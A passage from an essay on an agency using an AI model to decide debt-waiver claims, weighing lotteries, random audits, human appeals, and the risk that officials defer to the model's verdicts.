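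A lottery makes more sense when there isn't enough of something for everyone with an equal claim. The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness then requires equal chances, and that people with slightly weaker claims should get somewhat smaller chances rather than none. Hedden and Raghavan think the second part is far from obvious, and that it may be fair simply to give the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Even if Broome is right, his argument applies better to kidneys than to debt waivers, because the agency can waive both Marta's and Joseph's debts if their claims are equal. The agency could still use chance to select files for officials to check for errors. This would make verdicts less consistent only where an official overruled the model.

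An appeal to an official is the most independent check, because she can meet Joseph and notice what the file leaves out. A second model is a weaker check. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

The official may not be independent of the model, though. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that reliance on the same few models is making people's perspectives and reasoning more alike. Spiro found no clear sign that human forecasters had moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared, but these forecasters were unusually skilled, and the test would probably have missed a small effect. If the official copied the model in half of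 all appeals, the 4% in the table would rise to 12%. The agency could reduce that risk by having her reach her own verdict before she sees the model's.

Appeals also bring back some of the old inconsistency. Two claimants with the same file may get different answers because only one of them appeals, or because their appeals reach different officials. The agency can limit this by requiring officials to state their reasons. If an official finds that the model's decision didn't account for a relevant fact, and the agency agrees, it can change how the model treats that fact and reopen similar files, so that the correction also helps claimants who didn't appeal.
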